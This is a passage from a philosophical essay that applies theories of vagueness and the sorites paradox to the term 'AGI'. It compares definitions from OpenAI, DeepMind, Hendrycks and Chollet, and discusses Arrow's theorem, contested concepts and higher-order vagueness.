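Each of the argument's 250 steps is almost completely true, but its conclusion is completely false. Whether the fault lies in the premises or the reasoning depends on how we define validity. If a valid argument only has to lead from completely true premises to a completely true conclusion, the reasoning is valid, but 250 of the premises are slightly less than completely true. Kenton Machina proposed a stricter standard, on which the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise. The reasoning fails that standard too, because "system 949 is an AGI" and "if system 949 is an AGI, then system 948 is" are both true to degree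 0.996, while "system 948 is an AGI" is true only to degree 0.992.

Degree theories have trouble with Fine's penumbral connections. The usual rule gives an "and" sentence the degree of its less true part. "System 800 is an AGI" has degree 0.4, and "system 825 is not an AGI" has degree 0.5, so "system 800 is an AGI and system 825 is not" has degree 0.4, although it should be plainly false. The same rules make "some system is the first AGI" half true, which won't satisfy people who think there must be a first AGI or people who think there can't be one.

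Dorothy Edgington avoids this by not calculating the truth of a compound sentence from the degrees of its parts alone. Her degrees, which she calls verities, combine like probabilities, so the relation between the parts matters. Since system 825 can do everything that system 800 can, the troublesome sentence gets a verity of 0. The claim that some system is the first AGI gets a verity of 1, even though the claim that a given system is the first gets only 0.004 for each of the 250 candidates from system 701 to system 950. This is close to supervaluationism with numerical degrees added, and anyone who disliked supervaluationism for implying a first AGI that is no system in particular will dislike Edgington's view for the same reason.

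Nobody could say why system 825 should be an AGI to degree 0.5 rather than 0.48, and the scale has exact turning points at 700 and 950, although it was meant to have no exact boundary. Mark Sainsbury said of multiplying sharp lines in this way that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers degree theorists a reply by analogy. A triangle is a poor model of a circle, but a polygon with a thousand sides is a good one, even though a circle has no straight sides. Nicholas Smith combines degrees with the supervaluationist's idea that a word can have several acceptable interpretations, so no assignment of numbers is uniquely correct.

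These are good defences of degrees as a model, but they make the numbers less informative. If a company announced that its new system was an AGI to degree 0.83, the figure would partly reflect the scale the company had chosen. Graff has a related complaint about the explanation of the premise's appeal. She sees no reason to expect people to confuse a very high degree of truth with complete truth until someone says what a degree of truth is.

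### A boundary that moves

Graff's own theory starts from how people use vague words for different purposes. She imagines a casting agent looking for someone to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair. The agent turns away an actor because he isn't bald. The next day the agent needs someone to play Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little hair, and tells the same actor that at least he is bald. The agent can be right both times. Similarly, an employer who wants a machine to run an office unattended might use "AGI" only for systems that can do more than 900 tasks, while a teacher explaining how these machines differ from chess programs might use it for systems that can do at least 750.

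Contextualists use shifts like this to explain the heap argument. Kamp first developed this idea in *The Paradox of the Heap* (1981). On his account, each step is true in the context in which someone considers it. Once you have accepted that system 811 isn't an AGI, that judgment becomes part of the conversation and commits you to saying the same of the almost identical system 812. But no coherent context could include the general premise, because it would force you to give opposite verdicts on the same system. Kamp therefore counts the general premise as false even though all its instances are true, which requires an unusual logic for "every".

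Diana Raffman's 1994 version is more psychological. Suppose a speaker goes up the series saying "not an AGI" and at some point switches to "AGI". Raffman predicted that the speaker would then also become disposed to reclassify the last few systems she had rejected, and later experiments supported this. The speaker would therefore never judge two neighbouring systems differently by the same standard, so she could change her verdict without crossing a boundary.

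Graff keeps ordinary logic and bivalence. She analyses "expensive" as "costs significantly more than is typical", and which differences are significant depends on our interests. Someone making coffee treats two scoops as the same even if one has a few more grains, because telling them apart wouldn't be worth the trouble. When we compare systems 811 and 812, their similarity is so obvious that they count as the same for present purposes, so the boundary can't fall between them. It always falls between some other pair that nobody is considering, and the step of the heap argument linking that pair is false.

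She illustrates this with an eccentric art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange paintings in another. The collector receives a canvas painted as a spectrum from red to orange. If she cuts it in half without thinking and hangs the halves, she can truthfully say that one room has only red and the other only orange. If she studies the canvas for the right place to cut, she will never find it.

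Unlike Williamson or Fine, Graff can explain why we believed the general premise, since each instance is true while we are testing it. A drawback of her view is that truth seems to depend on where we direct our attention.

Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, objects to both kinds of theory. He puts the heap argument into a single long sentence, which for AGI would read "if this is an AGI then that is too, and if that is, then the next one is, and so on". In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", "now" has to refer to the same time for both people. If "AGI" worked like "now", its meaning would have to stay fixed throughout the long sentence, so a shift in meaning could not block the conclusion. Raffman (2005), in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*, defends contextualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she replies that vague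 words do not work like "now". We can say "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", and the standard for "big" changes halfway through. Such shifts are therefore possible, although it is easier to see why the standard changes between elephants and fleas than between two nearly identical AI systems.

Another objection is that an argument doesn't need anyone to think about it. Even if nobody reads the thousand premises, they can't all be true together with the claims about the two ends of the series. A theory about what happens to speakers as they go through the series doesn't seem to address that version of the argument.

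Raffman has since developed a theory that doesn't depend on context, in which a vague word has many permissible stopping places even when the context is fixed. For ballerinas in 2024, one person might stop applying "old" at 33 and another at 32, and neither would be wrong. The general premise is false on each way of using the word, because everyone stops somewhere. But the stopping places are arbitrary and other speakers needn't follow them, so she doesn't regard them as boundaries. If Astra was in the middle range, then on this view Brockman was entitled to call it an AGI "for me personally", but nobody else had a reason to follow him.

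### Nothing is an AGI

In 1979 Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler proposed accepting the heap argument's conclusion. On this view, often called nihilism, vague words apply to nothing. None of the 1,001 systems is an AGI, not even the one that can do every task on the list. No future system would be one either, so the answer to "has AGI arrived?" would always be no.

Unger can't accept both the upward and downward heap arguments, because they contradict each other. He accepts the upward one and rejects the downward one's starting premise, that system 1,000 is an AGI. But he has to treat opposite terms the same way, so he must conclude that nobody is rich or poor, bald or hairy. A sceptic about AI who borrowed his argument would also have to conclude that nothing is unintelligent.

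Unger granted that it is still useful to talk as if there were children, and he could say the same about AGI. That makes the theory easier to accept, but the original problem remains. We would still want to know when it becomes useful to call a system an AGI, and being able to do one more small task never seems to make the difference there either.

In 1975, Michael Dummett reached a different pessimistic conclusion about words such as those for colours. He thought the rules for using them really do include tolerance, which makes the words incoherent. If the same is true of "AGI", the rules for using it support contradictory verdicts on the same system. One difficulty with calling all vague words incoherent is that "vague" seems to be vague too, so the claim itself would use an incoherent word.

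### What each theory allows

| Theory | What is wrong with the heap argument? | Can there be a clear case of AGI? | Is there a sharp boundary? | Does the word's meaning alone let us know the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One step is false | Yes | Yes, but nobody can locate it | No |
| Supervaluationism | The general premise is false, though no single step is | Yes | No. Some system is the first AGI, but none in particular | No |
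| Degree theories | Many steps are slightly less than true, or the reasoning loses truth | Yes | No. Truth rises gradually | No |
| Contextualism and interest-relativity | The standard shifts as we go through the series | Yes | On Graff's version yes, but it moves with our interests | No |
| Nihilism | Nothing. Its conclusion is true | No | No | No, because there is no date |

All the theories except nihilism allow clear cases, so the vagueness of "AGI" is not by itself a reason to think the question can never get a yes. But none of them lets anyone work out the date of the first AGI from the meaning of the word, even with a complete record of what every system could do and when. To get a date, people would have to add something, such as an agreed cut-off or a purpose exact enough to supply one. Cut-offs of 750 and 900 tasks could put the arrival of AGI in different years, and both would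 fit the word's current meaning.

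## Is the dispute about one blurred line or about several different properties?

In the series of 1,001 systems, everybody agreed that the number of tasks a system could do was what mattered, and only the cut-off was in doubt. In real disputes about AGI, people often disagree about which property matters. Some researchers judge a system by the paid work it can do, some by its memory and reasoning, and others by how quickly it learns. If they are using "AGI" for several different properties, finding the exact cut-off for one of them would not end the dispute.

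### What the leading definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably (included in the survey of definitions in *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024). Both proposals tie AGI to something people care about, but economic value is not a property of a mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a machine may replace a worker because it is cheap, and that it may equal human thinking in an activity that nobody pays for. The Charter also leaves open whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most of the wage bill. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated OpenAI's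 mission without defining AGI.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, grades systems by depth and breadth of performance. In depth, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso but a narrow one. The language models of 2024 reached only "Emerging", the lowest general level, which means they were about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the framework doesn't specify which tasks to use, or how many of them make a system general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports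 that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to dividing breadth into just "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It divides general intelligence into ten domains, including mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed. The domains are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each domain contributes 10% of the score, and an AGI needs 100%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. The definition leaves out manual skill, and it concerns human-level AI rather than what the paper calls "economy-level" AI.

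François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills that its preparation did not cover, rather than how much it can do. On this view, a child who learns a card game in an afternoon is more intelligent than a program that needs ten million practice games to master it, even if the program then beats the child.

These definitions describe different properties rather than different amounts of one property, because a system could satisfy some of them without the others. An AI might outperform people in most jobs but forget everything overnight and have to look it up again each morning. It could meet the Charter's definition but fail that of Hendrycks and colleagues. An AI that exactly matched a well-educated adult would pass their test, but it would not outperform surgeons, pilots or tax lawyers at their own work. A system that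 learned quickly but knew almost nothing at first might satisfy Chollet's definition, yet lack the knowledge to do a job.

### What if there is no general intelligence?

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She says that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can interfere with each other. For example, young children learn fast because their minds are growing and changing rapidly, but this also makes them poor long-term planners.

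People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a shared factor they call *g*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain, however, that the statistical method behind *g* can show that a common cause would account for the results but can't rule out other explanations.

Gopnik's argument is strongest against the view that general intelligence is one underlying power. It is much weaker against the Charter or Hendrycks and colleagues, since a machine could match people at ten separate abilities even if nothing united them. Trade-offs between abilities wouldn't prevent this either, because the standard is human performance, and people have the same trade-offs. If "AGI" does mean a single power and Gopnik is right that there isn't one, the answer to "has AGI arrived?" will always be no. Unger reached the same answer from the small steps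 in the heap argument, while Gopnik's argument rests on a view about minds.

### One claim, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, illustrates how much can depend on the choice of definition. It reconstructs an argument common between 2023 and 2025 that the generative systems of the time were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It then tests this claim against five families of definition and one position that rejects them all, using published evidence from 2024 and 2025.

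| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of human labour | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth | "Levels of AGI" | No, only "Emerging" |
| A human cognitive profile | Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
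| Efficiency in learning | Chollet's ARC-AGI tests | No. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on puzzles that people find easy |
| Nothing, because no single definition is available or desirable | Critics who see intelligence as a matter of values | Neither yes nor no |

The claim combines the well-educated adult from the fourth row with the method of counting from the first. Beating an adult at many individual tasks is much easier than matching her across the full range, because a system can do the first and still fail at other tasks. Someone who hears "better than a well-educated adult" may think of the harder standard when the evidence meets only the easier one.

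A defender of the claim could reply that the harder standard is too demanding. If a system does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it may seem petty to refuse to call it AGI because of its memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, and holds that people should make that argument openly.

The verdicts call for some caution. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim, selected the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring, and according to the paper, nobody has yet checked whether other people would score the definitions the same way. Regrouping the definitions on a different principle produced the same split, but Aguilera Briones made both groupings. A no in the table also applies only to the systems of 2024 and 2025, not to Astra. Still, the main point doesn't depend on the scoring, since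 one definition is plainly about jobs and another about long-term memory.

### Why the definitions are coming apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that people could once expect AI to meet the various definitions of AGI at roughly the same time. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee's and then a person's, a system that could do most jobs would probably also have remembered well and learned quickly. But progress has been what she calls "jagged", with systems far ahead at some tasks and weak at others, so AI could meet one definition long before it meets another.

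Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. In the early 2000s the cloud was still distant, and pointing towards it was enough to distinguish a broadly capable machine from a spam filter. Today's systems are inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. She notes that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was at least a decade away. One speaker may use "AGI" to mean an existing model with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without us, and a third a machine that works exactly like a human brain, "consciousness and all".

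The cloud is a good picture of the confusion, but it mixes blurred edges with different meanings. Toner's three speakers have different machines in mind, rather than hesitating over the same borderline case. Her advice suits a problem of different meanings better than one of vagueness, because she wants people to stop saying "AGI" and name the milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research, an AI as adaptable as a person, or one that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

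Her argument also works in reverse. If later systems overcome the weaknesses of today's, one of them could meet most of the definitions at once. For that system, it would hardly matter which of those definitions a speaker meant.

### Would separate names end the argument?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for whether a dispute is only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still find something to disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was verbal. When a word has several senses, each can have its own label, so people can discuss "AGI-1" and "AGI-2" without agreeing on which one deserves the name "AGI".

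Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, made a related point in *Disguised Queries* (2008). He imagines a factory that sorts blue, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from red cubes called rubes. Bleggs nearly always contain vanadium, and rubes nearly always contain palladium. When a blue egg turns up with palladium inside, a worker wants to know whether it is really a blegg. But if the factory sorts the objects for their metal, she already knows which bin to put it in and has nothing left to discover about the object.

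Someone who asks "Is Astra an AGI?" may similarly be asking about jobs, safety or a contract, and each purpose needs a different definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that someone who uses "AGI" to trigger safety precautions can reasonably accept false alarms, while a forecaster will prefer a definition that follows measurable trends.

If ambiguity is the whole problem, the dispute should fade once people use a separate name for each property. Brockman and Walsh would agree about which jobs Astra can do, how well it remembers and how fast it learns. The 2023 dispute over "sparks" of AGI was largely about what the term meant, whereas the one over Astra is partly about the facts.

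The new names would still be vague, though, since "most economically valuable work" has borderline cases of its own.

### A word worth fighting over

People may keep arguing even after every sense of "AGI" has its own name, because they want "AGI" itself to keep the sense they prefer. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas such as art and democracy "essentially contested concepts", whose proper use competent speakers never settle. The words for these concepts praise as well as describe. Two citizens can agree on every fact about their country's elections and still dispute whether it is democratic, because each wants to reserve the praise for their own idea of democracy.

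Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A definition that counts only paid work implies that unpaid work is worth less, and one that leaves out physical tasks implies that manual work is worth less than mental work. On their account, researchers lack an agreed definition of AGI because they have conflicting values, and a better test would not produce agreement.

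Besides a long argument, Gallie's account requires a shared example that all the rivals recognise and claim to follow. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The obvious candidate is the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the only existing example of general intelligence, but Gopnik denies that it is one.

If AGI were essentially contested, we'd also expect people to hold on to the word. Those who disagree about justice don't propose to stop talking about it. Toner does propose this for "AGI", and Altman has called it an irrelevant marketing term, which suggests that it is easier to give up than Gallie's examples. (Altman's company still has it in its mission statement, however.)

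### Many dimensions and no agreed weighting

Disagreement could also persist because whether a word applies can depend on several properties at once. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) discusses words such as "healthy". Whether Suzy is healthy depends on her heart, muscles, bones, freedom from disease and so on. If Suzy has the better heart and Bill the better muscles, who is healthier depends on how much each counts, and the meaning of "healthy" may allow several answers.

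Some theories of such words would say neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that one of them is, but that it may be vague which. They point out that "at least as healthy as" produces its own heap argument. Imagine a row of possible Suzys, all with muscles slightly worse than Bill's, each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first is not at least as healthy as Bill and the last clearly is, but nobody can identify where in the row the change happens.

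D'Ambrosio and Hedden write about adjectives, but they think nouns can arguably work the same way, and "AGI" looks like a good candidate. If "AGI" does work this way, we could know everything about two models and still be unable to say which is closer to being an AGI. The order of the series would then be vague, as well as the cut-off.

A formula might seem to solve this by combining the dimensions into one ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explore the problem by treating dimensions like voters. Suppose that three systems, A, B and C, come out in this order:

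| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A | B | C |
| Memory | B | C | A |
| Learning | C | A | B |

System A beats B on reasoning and learning, B beats C on reasoning and memory, and C beats A on memory and learning. If we rank each pair by the majority of these three dimensions, the ranking is circular and no system comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't special to majorities. His theorem, applied to dimensions, concerns five modest demands on a method of ranking:

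- It works for any combination of orders on the separate dimensions.
- A system that is better on every dimension is better overall.
- The overall comparison of two systems depends only on how those two compare on each dimension.
- No single dimension always decides the result.
- The overall ranking covers every pair and never runs in a circle.

When there are at least three systems and several dimensions, no method that uses only the order of the systems on each dimension can meet all these demands. Methods that use more information can. For example, we can add up weighted scores if we know how much better one system's memory is than another's and can compare that gain with a gain in reasoning. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) argues that, on a sufficiently flexible view of measurement, we can combine even dimensions that have quite different kinds of scale.

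But somebody has to choose the formula. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally to favour breadth, while *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models' scores under a range of ways of combining abilities. Researchers haven't agreed on the list of dimensions either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a new map of cognitive abilities on the grounds that earlier efforts missed part of human cognition.

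Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle for AGI than it might appear, because deciding whether a system is an AGI doesn't require a ranking. We could require human level on every dimension, which needs no weights. But then one odd weakness would disqualify an otherwise brilliant system, which many people would think absurd.

To confirm this diagnosis, we'd need to find people who accept the same list of abilities and the same results for each system, but reach different verdicts because they weigh the abilities differently. Two researchers who disagree about how much a poor memory matters fit this description. Ambiguity better explains the disagreement between the Charter and Chollet. The Charter's criterion is economically valuable work and Chollet's is speed of learning, and changing the weights given to abilities would not turn one criterion into the other.

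### Is "AGI" undefined without a list of tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* makes a more drastic claim. According to its author, Angshul Majumdar, someone who calls a system an AGI without further detail hasn't said anything false, but hasn't said anything well defined either. Majumdar replaces the plain statement with this one:

- AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ gives the probability of each task's coming up, Π scores the system's performance, and B limits its resources, such as time and computing power. The system must satisfy nine conditions, which include learning during a task, carrying skills over to new tasks, using tools and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The condition for breadth, for a task τ drawn at random from the mix μ, is:

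- P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The system's chance of scoring below the pass mark θ on a random task must be at most δ. If δ is 5%, the system may fail up to one task in twenty.

The first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. This is true, but Majumdar proves it with mixes that contain only one task. One mix is a task the system does well, the other is a task it does badly, and Majumdar sets the pass marks between the two scores. Nobody would call a system generally intelligent because it was good at one task, so we learn little from the proof about the broad mixes people have in mind.

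Another theorem is about fragility. Majumdar claims in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof requires changing a share of the mix larger than δ. Suppose that δ is 5% and the system fails 1% of its tasks. Its failure rate would exceed 5% only if more than four percentage points of the mix shifted towards tasks it fails. Only a system already at the limit can lose its status through a tiny change, as we'd expect of a borderline case. Similarly, Majumdar states a theorem about robustness for definitions that tolerate some failures, but the proof works only for those that tolerate none.

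Majumdar also argues that no computer program could certify AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem covers programs that may run for ever, but Majumdar's agents have limited budgets, so they have to stop. If the list of tasks is also finite, a tester could in principle run each agent on all of them. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it only rules out a method that works for every program, so someone might still establish the answer for a particular one.

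Any claim about AGI presupposes some range of tasks. "Bill is tall" also presupposes a comparison, since a tall jockey would make a short basketball player, but it makes sense even when nobody has spelled the comparison out. Two of Majumdar's corollaries leave room for this by allowing a speaker to specify a restricted class of task mixes instead of a single one. Ordinary speakers do roughly that when they talk about most of the intellectual work that people do. If a system meets the conditions under every mix in the class, it doesn't matter which one the speaker had in mind. Majumdar calls AGI forecasts that don't specify the tasks "category errors", but on this reading they are only as imprecise as the range of tasks they assume.

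### What each diagnosis does to a definite yes

If "AGI" is ambiguous, nobody can answer the question until someone splits it into separate questions. The answer could then be a definite yes for paid work and a definite no for learning. A headline that reported a yes to one question as the arrival of AGI would mislead some readers.

A definite yes is harder to reach if AGI is an essentially contested concept. A system might meet one party's standard beyond any doubt, and another party would still have a legitimate objection. More evidence about the system would not resolve their disagreement, though they could agree to accept the verdict of a panel or a vote.

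If the only difficulty is that AGI has many dimensions, a definite yes is possible whenever all reasonable ways of weighting those dimensions agree. A system at least as good as people on every dimension would qualify under any of these weightings.

Much also depends on which definitions are allowed. Toner's list includes one by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel that requires a program to have "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Another definition is the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A model that did every desk job perfectly would fail the coffee test because it had no body, and its work wouldn't prove that it had feelings.

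If even one permissible meaning of "AGI" requires consciousness, competence at tasks alone can never make "this system is an AGI" super-true, that is, true on every permissible way of making the word exact. Similarly, if one permissible meaning requires a body, competence at desk work alone can't make it super-true. A robot could meet the requirement for a body by doing a physical task such as making coffee, but no list of completed tasks guarantees that the system is conscious.

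There are good reasons to exclude such meanings. None of the four leading definitions requires feelings, and Toner treats conscious AI as a separate milestone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also mention the argument that whether a machine needs human-like processes to achieve human-like results is an open empirical question, which shouldn't be settled in advance by definition. If speakers accept these reasons, "conscious AGI" becomes a different sense of the term, and doubts about consciousness can't prevent a definite yes about performance. But if Gallie's diagnosis is right, a person who insists on consciousness is as much a party to the dispute as anyone else, and the others can't settle it by choosing a definition that excludes her view.

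## Could a system be a clear case of AGI?

If speakers agreed on which standards for AGI to allow, one system might meet them all. It would then be a clear case, an AGI wherever anyone reasonably drew the line. The argument that this could happen has three premises:

- A vague word can have clear cases.
- A system that met every reasonable standard for AGI would be a clear case of AGI.
- Such a system is possible.

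If all three are true, there could be a clear case of AGI, whether or not anyone has built one yet.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is hard to deny without accepting nihilism, the view that nobody is tall. But some vague terms have no clear cases. "Elderly dragon" is vague, because a dragon could be borderline elderly, but it has no clear cases because there are no dragons. The other two premises have to show that "AGI" is more like "tall" than like "elderly dragon".

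The second premise looks true by definition, but "reasonable" is vague too. People will be unsure whether it is reasonable to demand that an AGI make discoveries as important as Einstein's. A system that met even the standards people were unsure about would avoid this problem.

A greater difficulty is that some reasonable standards may not be about what a system can do. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revived an old objection to judging intelligence by performance. In principle, a large enough look-up table could contain a good answer to anything a person might type. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says his point is conceptual. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related argument that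 higher benchmark scores are not evidence that a real system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because available benchmarks don't cover all of them.

This objection doesn't refute the second premise, but we would find it harder to tell whether a system satisfies that premise. We might have to know how the system works as well as what it can do.

One argument against the third premise is that engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, and that this is impossible because no mathematical model can predict such a complex system. But engineers probably don't need to emulate the brain. They built programs that play chess and write essays without doing so, and they may reach other human abilities in the same way. Some critics object more fundamentally that a computer can only ever imitate intelligence. They raised this objection in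 February 2026 against a claim that AGI had already arrived.

### Is "clear case" vague too?

In the series of 1,001 systems, the clear cases of AGI began at exactly 950 tasks, but nobody could justify choosing 950 over 949. If that boundary is blurred, a heap argument may apply to "clear case of AGI" too.

Philosophers study this with the operator "determinately", written D. D A(k) means that system *k* is determinately an AGI, or in other words a clear case. A borderline system is neither determinately an AGI nor determinately not one:

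- ¬D A(k) ∧ ¬D ¬A(k)

At first the operator seems to help. The plain statement that the series has no sharp boundary was enough to restart the heap argument. Wright (1992), in *Is higher order vagueness coherent*, considers a safer statement, which for AGI says that no clear non-AGI comes immediately before a clear AGI:

- ¬∃k (D ¬A(k) ∧ D A(k+1))

Philosophers call this a gap principle. It implies that if system 950 is clearly an AGI, system 949 is not clearly a non-AGI. But system 949 might still be borderline, so the principle can't be applied again to reach a conclusion about system 948.

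Suppose that "determinately an AGI" is vague too. We then need a second gap principle, that no system that is clearly not a clear case comes immediately before one that clearly is:

- ¬∃k (D ¬D A(k) ∧ D D A(k+1))

Wright's paradox is that this principle, if it is itself determinately true, leads back to the heap:

1. Suppose that system *k* is clearly not a clear case.
2. Suppose also that system *k* + 1 is a clear case.
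3. Then system *k* + 1 is clearly a clear case.
4. The gap principle rules out the combination of 1 and 3, so system *k* + 1 is not a clear case after all.
5. Line 4 follows from things that are themselves clear, so system *k* + 1 is clearly not a clear case.

This step takes the argument from one system to the next. If we start from system 0 and repeat the step a thousand times, we conclude that no system in the series, including system 1,000, is a clear case of AGI.

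*A Note on the Logic of (Higher-Order) Vagueness* (1993) traces Wright's paradox to the rule that lets us infer, from a statement, the same statement with "determinately" in front. The paper accepts the rule for statements we have established, but not for those we have only supposed, and Wright's paradox applies the rule, or its equivalent, to suppositions. If the rule worked for suppositions, we could suppose that system 825 is an AGI, infer that it is determinately one, and conclude that if it is an AGI, it is a clear case. The same reasoning would show that if it is not an AGI, it is clearly not one, so there would be no borderline cases.

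Delia Graff Fara, whose earlier work under the name Graff supplied the art collector with the red and orange canvas, found a version without that weakness. In *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003), her target is the view that borderline statements are neither true nor false and that whatever is true is determinately true. People who hold this view need a gap principle at every level to explain why no level seems to have a sharp boundary. But then they can argue as follows:

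- System 0 is not an AGI, so it is determinately not an AGI.
- By the first gap principle, system 1 is not determinately an AGI, and this too is determinate.
- By the next gap principle, system 2 is not determinately determinately an AGI.
- After 1,000 steps, system 1,000 is not an AGI with "determinately" repeated 1,000 times.

But system 1,000 is an AGI. By their own rule, we can therefore put "determinately" in front of that statement as many times as we like, so they have contradicted themselves.

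Epistemicists avoid the problem because they don't accept the rule. Others can weaken the rule or drop one of the gap principles, but dropping a principle suggests a sharp boundary at that level. Michael Tye tries to avoid exact divisions by stating his theory in language that is itself vague. Sainsbury rejects the idea that vague words sort things into compartments. He thinks a vague word applies to things more as a magnetic pole attracts iron.

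Wright himself came to think that higher-order vagueness is "no basic datum but an illusion" that comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness (*The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, 2010). He later concluded that there are no definite borderline cases, and that nobody is therefore ever obliged to call a case borderline. Raffman found some support for this in experiments in which a minority of fluent speakers drew a sharp line between yellow and orange. Sceptics also point out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases.

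Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that repeating "borderline" is meaningful but confusing, so people avoid it, just as they rarely say "I know that I know that I know". Twilight is the borderline between day and night, yet it is hard to say exactly when twilight begins. Defenders also think some borderline cases *are* compulsory, since a pupil who couldn't recognise a borderline case of "noonish" would not have learned the word.

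If the defenders are right, the limit at 950 becomes a blurred band, perhaps from 930 to 970. A system in that band might be an AGI without being clearly a clear case. But system 1,000 would be unaffected, and if it seems too close to the band, we can imagine a longer series. Fara's contradiction depends on system 1,000 being an AGI. It would be strange to deny that just to keep a principle about "determinately", as it would be to doubt that a man with no hair is bald because the logic of baldness is difficult.

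### "Most tasks" and "every task"

Some wordings of a definition leave more borderline cases than others. The linguist Christopher Kennedy distinguishes relative adjectives such as "tall" from absolute ones such as "full". The context has to supply a standard for "tall", and even a phrase that names a comparison group, such as "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", has borderline cases.

The standard for "full" is the top of its scale. A glass is full when it can hold no more, which is why we can say "completely full" but not "completely tall". People do call a theatre full when two seats are empty, but if challenged they usually admit that it isn't quite full.

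"Can do most tasks" is vague, like "tall". On a list of 1,000 tasks, "most" might mean 501, but people often use it for a much larger majority. "Can do every task" has a definite threshold, like "full". Only system 1,000, which can do all the tasks, meets that standard, and the heap argument fails because losing one task plainly makes a difference.

The drawback is that a single failure disqualifies a system, a standard no human would meet. Suppose a system succeeds at each task 99.9% of the time and its failures are independent. Its chance of completing all 1,000 tasks is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so it would fail the test more often than it passed.

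*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises a similar all-or-nothing habit in research on language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next. Some researchers had concluded from failures on enlarged logic puzzles that the models don't think, and from failures on altered stories about other people's beliefs that they can't understand other minds. The paper objects that these capacities come in degrees and vary among people. "Every task" is also less exact than it looks, because somebody must decide what counts as a task and how well the system has to do it.

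### Clear from a distance, or only in hindsight

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the pursuit of AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver leaving Chicago only needs to know to head west. Near the coast, she has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and she may find that people disagree about whether Santa Cruz is in the Bay Area.

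The Bay Area comparison also supports the argument that a system could be a clear case of AGI. A driver who has parked in the middle of San Francisco is in the Bay Area on any map. The comparison is weaker if the rival definitions of AGI describe very different properties, because the towns of the Bay Area are close together.

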